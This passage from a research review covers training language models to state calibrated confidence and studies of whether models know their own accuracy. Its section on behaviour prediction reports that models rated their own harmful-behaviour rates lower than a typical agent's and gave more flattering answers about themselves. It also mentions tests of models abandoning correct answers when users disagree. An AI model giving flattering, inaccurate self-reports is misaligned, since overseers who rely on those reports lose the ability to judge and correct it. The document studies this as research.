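| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 66.3% | 65.1% |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0% | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

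RLCR was more accurate than the correctness-only reward in three of the six rows and less accurate in the other three, though by only 0.2 points in one of those. The three tests of Qwen3-8B gave different results, although all used problems from the same training collection, DeepScaleR. Wang and colleagues describe GRPO with the division that Damani and colleagues left out, and RLCR didn't reduce accuracy in their test, so the division can't be the whole explanation. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on details of the training run, since a general conflict between accuracy and honest confidence would have shown up more consistently.

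DCPO's advantage in calibration was also inconsistent. In Fan and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-8B, DCPO had an ECE of 0.217, worse than RLCR's 0.159 and no better than GRPO's 0.199. Wang and colleagues found DCPO slightly better than RLCR, with an ECE of 0.122 against 0.145.

### Reading confidence without sampling a number

Fan and colleagues think having the model write its confidence as text is a weakness of these methods. If the model gets a low reward for writing "0.9", it learns to write "0.9" less often, but it doesn't learn whether the number should have been higher or lower unless it happens to try other values. The randomness in choosing a number also adds noise. Even after RLCR or DCPO training, the models used only a few numbers and often gave the same one to right and wrong answers.

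Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO (confidence readout), takes the confidence directly from the model's probabilities. They add two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. If $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the raw scores that the model gives these tokens after its answer and analysis, its confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}.$$

This number, $c$, can take any value between 0 and 1 and varies smoothly with the model's weights. Training can therefore reduce the squared distance $(c - \text{target})^2$ directly, as in supervised learning, while GRPO continues to train the answers. The target combines the response's own result with the group average, as in DCPO, but squaring the distance avoids the overconfidence that DCPO's unsquared distance can produce.

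CREDO also uses confidence to improve the answers. It gives more weight to surprising responses, such as confident mistakes or unexpected successes, because the model has more to learn from them.

The table shows results on mathematics for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the average of the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. Computing this average requires no further training.

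| Method | ECE | AUROC of the written number | AUROC of the average over possible numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.472 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| GRPO | 0.199 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

CREDO had an ECE of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.93, and its accuracy of 75.2% was also the highest. Of the half of its answers in which it was most confident, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.2% for RLCR and 92.7% for GRPO. When trained on mathematics and tested on programming problems, CREDO was also better calibrated than the other methods, though its ECE rose to 0.138.

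The last column is strong evidence for the readout view. GRPO never rewarded accurate confidence, but averaging over the confidence numbers its model could have written gave almost the same AUROC as it did for the two methods that rewarded it. Much of the difference between the methods was in how well a single written number reflected the model's information about whether its answer was correct.

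Fan and colleagues tested this further by training a small separate predictor alongside ordinary GRPO, without using confidence to train the answers. In a single run, the predictor had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.90, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.93 in the corresponding run. The predictor had to be trained deliberately on answers marked right or wrong, but training with a correctness reward had left most of the information it needed in the model.

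GRPO also raised the AUROC of the model's written confidence from 0.64 to 0.78, whereas AUROC fell in Ma and colleagues' run and in most of Finlay and colleagues' tests. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6% at the same time, so the remaining mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues found little change: AUROC went from 0.72 to 0.73 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.64 on general questions. A correctness-only reward therefore doesn't always make discrimination worse.

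CREDO's gain in accuracy is less certain than its gain in calibration. Removing the extra weight on surprising responses lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1%, but Fan and colleagues ran that test only once. CREDO's confidence comes from token probabilities, so a user will see it only if the developer displays it.

### Starting with a wider range of confidence

Wang and colleagues still have the model write its confidence as a number, but they change the starting point for reinforcement learning. A model can learn from a confidence value only if it sometimes produces that value. When they sampled responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

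They prove that this narrow range slows learning. If the model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and that value earns $u_i$ on average, the push on its raw score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average over all the values the model might state. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. The honest value has a much better expected Brier score, 0.21 against 0.57, but the push toward it is only about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong. With eight responses to a question, the model would try the honest value at least once in only about 8% of groups.

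As expected, RLCR training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC, because the model mostly shifted between a few high confidence scores. After training, its accuracy was 39% lower on MinervaMath, a set of harder problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The researchers then replace the confidence in each response with a target, which is the average of that response's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the model's success rate on the question. Most targets are 0 or 1, so the researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the new confidence from all the responses but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones, so it sees examples of low confidence without learning to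 repeat the mistakes in them.

The table shows averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | General: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.312 |
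| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT alone greatly improved calibration, but its training used only mathematics, and discrimination got worse on general questions. RLCR corrected this decline, and the two together did better than either alone. Starting from CalibSFT also improved AUROC and ECE for the other four reinforcement-learning methods Wang and colleagues tried, including DCPO. Damani and colleagues' short supervised stage had a similar effect on mathematics, although its examples contained analyses without confidence numbers.

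Even with CalibSFT, none of the five methods had an ECE below 0.17 on general questions. RLCR, DCPO and CREDO train only the confidence a model gives after it has finished answering, while RL-ARC, another method from autumn 2026, addresses confidence during the reasoning. That could matter most in long tasks, where Barkan and colleagues found that some models became more confident even as they worked toward a wrong solution.

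## What a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy

Training can greatly improve a model's confidence reports, but a higher AUROC doesn't show what those reports are based on. The model may have learned to use its weakness in chemistry, signs that a question is hard for every model, or its own uncertainty between two answers. These signals fail on different kinds of questions, so a developer needs to know which one a model relies on before trusting its confidence on unfamiliar questions.

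In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models made each prediction before answering and answered without writing out any reasoning.

For each question, the researchers calculated two numbers from the probabilities that the original model gave the options. Its *accuracy* on the question is the probability it gave the right option. Its *output consistency* measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

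$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model puts 97% on option B and 1% on each of three others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if B is right and 0.01 if B is wrong.

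Yax and colleagues then added LoRA weights and a linear probe at the model's last layer, and trained both to predict accuracy. They tested on whole topics held out of training: history, philosophy and computer science from MMLU-Pro; ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions from MedMCQA; and multiplication by a single digit from a set of generated arithmetic problems.

Before training, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the average was 0.73, and the correlation rose for every model and every set of questions. But the first figure comes from percentages the models wrote and the second from the probe, so training isn't the only difference between them. A probe fitted to the unchanged models would have been a fairer baseline, since a single linear layer on a frozen model achieved most of the gain in the ConfTuner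 experiments.

### Accuracy and consistency

The trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B behaved very differently on two of the tests.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. It was high where the model was consistently right, lower where its answers varied, and high on many questions that it consistently got wrong. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, though the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, confidence was low both where the model's answers varied and where it was consistently wrong.

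The other models showed broadly the same pattern. These models came to rely on consistency even though their training target was accuracy, whereas Steyvers and colleagues chose consistency as a training target.

A model that bases its confidence on consistency can still score fairly well. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions consistently, getting 50 right, and the other 40 inconsistently, getting 16 right. If it states 83% confidence on the first group and 40% on the second, it is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.73. But it gives its 10 consistent wrong answers the same confidence as its 50 consistent right ones.

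#### Distance from the training data

The held-out multiplication problems resembled the training arithmetic much more closely than philosophy questions resemble chemistry questions. To see whether this explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five question sets (four- and ten-option versions of MMLU-Pro and arithmetic, plus MedMCQA). The table shows confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a positive number means confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

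| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five sets | −0.13 |

Models that could identify their consistent mistakes in arithmetic couldn't do so in other subjects. Confidence also depended more on how consistently a model gave the same answer, and less on whether that answer was correct, the less a question resembled the closest training questions.

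The two signals also developed at different times. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence first came to follow consistency on both training and test questions. Over eight passes through the data, it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics. The models had in effect memorized which training questions they got wrong.

#### First-person and third-person knowledge

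Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because a model has access to how settled its answer is on any question. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, which an outsider gains by watching someone's results. Watching a person answer chemistry questions shows how good they are at chemistry, but not at history. On this account, a model can't detect a firmly held error in a new subject because a false belief produces the same internal signal as a true one. Xi and colleagues' probe similarly missed errors when Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer every time.

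A probe at the last layer might follow consistency simply because the model computes its option probabilities from that layer. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but its closer match to accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

The trained model may instead have done well on the arithmetic problems by learning some arithmetic, since the accuracy labels contain information about which option is correct. None of the test problems appeared in training, so to predict accuracy this well, the model had to work out whether the original model's preferred option was right. Learning arithmetic would also fit the weaker result halfway through the network, where the model has had fewer layers to do the calculation. Yax and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Asking the trained models to solve the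 problems wouldn't show whether they had learned arithmetic, because the training left them unable to answer questions.

### A shared sense of difficulty

If all models give inconsistent answers to the same questions, an outsider could predict a model's consistency as well as the model itself. Yax and colleagues didn't test whether one model could predict another's consistency. M. Moran and Mark Whiting made a related comparison in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They used 20 existing models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without further training. They asked each model whether it could answer questions from six benchmarks and recorded a yes or no for each question.

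On factual questions, the models' judgements mostly reflected a single scale of difficulty, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. On SQuAD, with the passages removed so that the models relied on memory, this scale accounted for about 55% of the variation. Judgements about mathematics and programming had a more complicated structure that violated the statistical method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

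The shared scale wasn't very accurate. On SQuAD, its correlation with a similar scale for actual performance was 0.59 across all questions, but only 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed substantially.

#### Pairwise calibration

To look for knowledge specific to each model, Moran and Whiting measured *pairwise calibration*. Take two models, A and B. For every question, record the difference in their confidence: +1 if only A says yes, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they agree. Then record the difference in their results in the same way. If A knows its own strengths, it should tend to do better than B on the questions where it alone says yes. A standard measure, Kendall's $\tau_b$, shows how well the two lists of differences agree:

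$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_c)(N - T_r)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs of questions. $C$ counts the pairs that both lists put in the same order, and $D$ counts those they put in opposite orders. $T_c$ and $T_r$ count the ties in confidence and in results. A value of 0 means a difference in confidence gives no information about which model will do better.

Two models can each have a good AUROC while their pairwise calibration is near zero. If both predict that they will get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, their confidence is informative, but the few differences between their predictions may be noise.

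The average $\tau_b$ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. These values are slightly above chance, but differences in overall accuracy between the models can produce them. Suppose B is so weak that it predicts it will fail every question, and does. The differences between the models then equal A's own judgements and results, so pairwise calibration is positive whenever A can tell easy questions from hard ones. Among models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

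Moran and Whiting also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping every judgement with its own result. This raised pairwise calibration well above its real value, except on MATH. In the real data, subtracting B's confidence from A's cancels out the models' shared sense of difficulty. After shuffling, it doesn't cancel out, because the two confidences usually come from different questions. So the models' confidence carried information, but nearly all of it was common to both.

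#### Why reasoning models seem to be an exception

On MATH, differences in confidence predicted differences in results even between equally accurate models. Almost all of this effect came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training, where the median $\tau_b$ was 0.129. The effect was not statistically significant between two reasoning models or between two ordinary ones. When Moran and Whiting asked reasoning models whether they could solve a problem, the models often solved it first and then judged their chances from the attempt.

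This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that slow reasoning improves a model's confidence estimates, but it limits the uses of those estimates. A user deciding whether a model should attempt a task that takes a lot of compute gains little if the model has to do the task before it can judge whether it can succeed.

#### The consensus of other models

Moran and Whiting found that a model's own judgement usually predicted its results less well than the average judgement of all the models. For this comparison, they asked one representative model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as its confidence.

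| Model and questions | AUROC of its own judgement | AUROC of the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, SQuAD | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, SQuAD | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The models' reasoning also contained useful information. For Gemini Flash on legal questions, a simple classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.79 by counting features such as "maybe" and "stuck" in the question and the reasoning before the judgement. The model's own judgement scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. This supports the view that models report some of their self-knowledge badly, though the classifier had the advantage of learning from answers marked right or wrong.

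A yes-or-no answer is a coarse measure, so it could miss a weak private signal like the one Ashuach and colleagues found in models' activations on factual questions. The signal gave a model's own activations an advantage of only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. It was absent in the earliest layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from retrieving a fact. The two results are compatible if most of this signal doesn't affect the model's stated judgement.

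### Predicting behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user disagreed. They compared 12 models' predictions with measured rates on nine sets of behavioural tests.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
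| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Showing models the test items improved their predictions. Asking them about themselves instead of AI agents in general mainly made their answers more flattering, without improving the predictions. Given only a description of the test, models estimated that their own rates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than a typical AI agent's.

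One of the nine sets measured accuracy by subject. Other models' results explained about 96% of the reliable variation in that accuracy, so a model had almost nothing to learn that was specific to itself. This makes the shared sense of difficulty seem less of a failure, because a shared scale is the right one to use if all models find the same subjects hard. But a shared scale can't be enough for individual questions, since Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models had different results on 20% to 25% of them.

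By contrast, in two tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model. The models still predicted poorly, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 even after they saw the items. But these tests involve many steps, and the models saw only the starting point.

#### Training on a behavioural record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The target was how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" instead of "no", a quirk that varies widely between models. Predictions for new categories of behaviour improved, with the correlation rising from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

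However, the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour it taught the models to predict, most of all in Llama-3.3-70B. A model can therefore learn to describe accurately how it used to behave. The gains also did not carry over consistently to the nine original sets of tests.

In another experiment, Llama-3.3-70B learned to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word. Its accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reports about its general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Steyvers and colleagues also found limited transfer between rating one answer and comparing two questions.

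### Training by evolution

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports much broader gains. In its method, ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), a model answers a trivia question and, in a separate prompt, says yes or no to whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matches whether the answer was correct. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, saying yes earns $2p$ points on average and saying no earns 1, so it should say yes only when $p$ is above 50%. Giving a wrong answer on purpose and saying no also earns 1, so the model never gains by doing this.

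Park and colleagues argue that ordinary gradient training is poorly suited to a reward that depends on two separate prompts. ESMA instead creates $N$ copies of the model and adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of copy $i$. It scores every copy and moves the original weights $\theta$ toward those that did best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat F_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

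where $\hat F_i$ is the copy's score relative to the average and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

The table compares training methods for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TriviaQA, using a version of $d'$. A hit is a yes on a question the model answers correctly, and a false alarm is a yes on one it gets wrong.

| Training | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 0.20 |
| Evolution, rewarding only correct answers | 44.2% | 0.24 |
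| Supervised training on yes-or-no labels | 38.8% | 0.40 |
| GRPO | 42.8% | 0.70 |
| ESMA | 41.9% | 0.93 |

Rewarding correct answers alone hardly improved self-knowledge, which supports the view that developers must train it on purpose. But this reward raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show what a large gain in capability would do to self-knowledge.

ESMA raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.75 while accuracy fell slightly, so the improvement can't be explained by the questions becoming easier for the model. The 3-billion-parameter model's result is harder to interpret because its accuracy rose from 35.7% to 51.2%. On that model, Kapoor and colleagues' calibration training cut ECE from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64. ESMA raised AUROC to 0.75.

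The 3-billion-parameter model's final $d'$ of 1.02 was also higher than those of much more capable systems. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly but claimed to know the answer 96.3% of the time, which gave it a $d'$ of 0.68. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94.

#### New questions, languages and facts

The improvement carried over to other questions without further training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, $d'$ rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on another trivia set, from 0.49 to 0.63 on questions in Spanish, and from 0.08 to 0.22 on ARC-Challenge's science questions. Park and colleagues also replaced the two prompts with one that allowed the reply "I don't know". The 3-billion-parameter model then answered or declined appropriately on 78.1% of questions, up from 59.9%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the original wording.

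A model might still claim to know an answer whenever the names in the question look familiar from pretraining. To rule this out, Park and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about invented events, then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia. ESMA raised $d'$ on the invented facts from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never practised judging whether it knew them. Accuracy on those facts stayed at about 51%.

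This control rules out familiarity from pretraining, but the model may still have recognised questions from its later training. It had trained on half of the invented question-and-answer pairs and answered about half of the questions correctly. If these were largely the same questions, it could have scored well by recognising which ones it had seen. A stricter test would show the model every question during training but teach it only some of the answers.

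ESMA's broad transfer doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Yax and colleagues. They found that consistency is the signal that transfers to new subjects, and a model could also use it in another language or for newly learned facts. Park and colleagues didn't separate consistent mistakes from inconsistent ones, so ESMA may have taught the models to say yes when their answers are consistent.

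### Comparing a model with an outsider

The usual test for private self-knowledge is to train two models on the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model has private information, it should predict itself better than the second model does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each to judge claims about how its own answers would change under different conditions. In both cases, the second model did as well as the first.

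*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation by another model, even a stronger one. A reasoning model can draw on reasoning that an outsider doesn't see, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. A model may therefore have private information about why it gave an answer without being much better than an outsider at judging whether the answer is right.

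None of the main experiments combines the three controls needed to separate these possibilities.

| Study | Tests training on new subjects or tasks | Compares the model with other models | Separates firm mistakes from hesitant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moran and Whiting | No training | Yes | No |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ashuach and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
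| Park and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

ESMA would be the most informative method to test with the two missing controls. Researchers could train a second model to predict whether the first answers correctly, then compare the two models' predictions on unfamiliar questions that the first consistently gets wrong. If neither model could identify those errors, ESMA would probably have taught the first model to report how consistent its answers are. If only the first model could, that would be strong evidence of self-knowledge beyond consistency and a sense of difficulty that the two models share.
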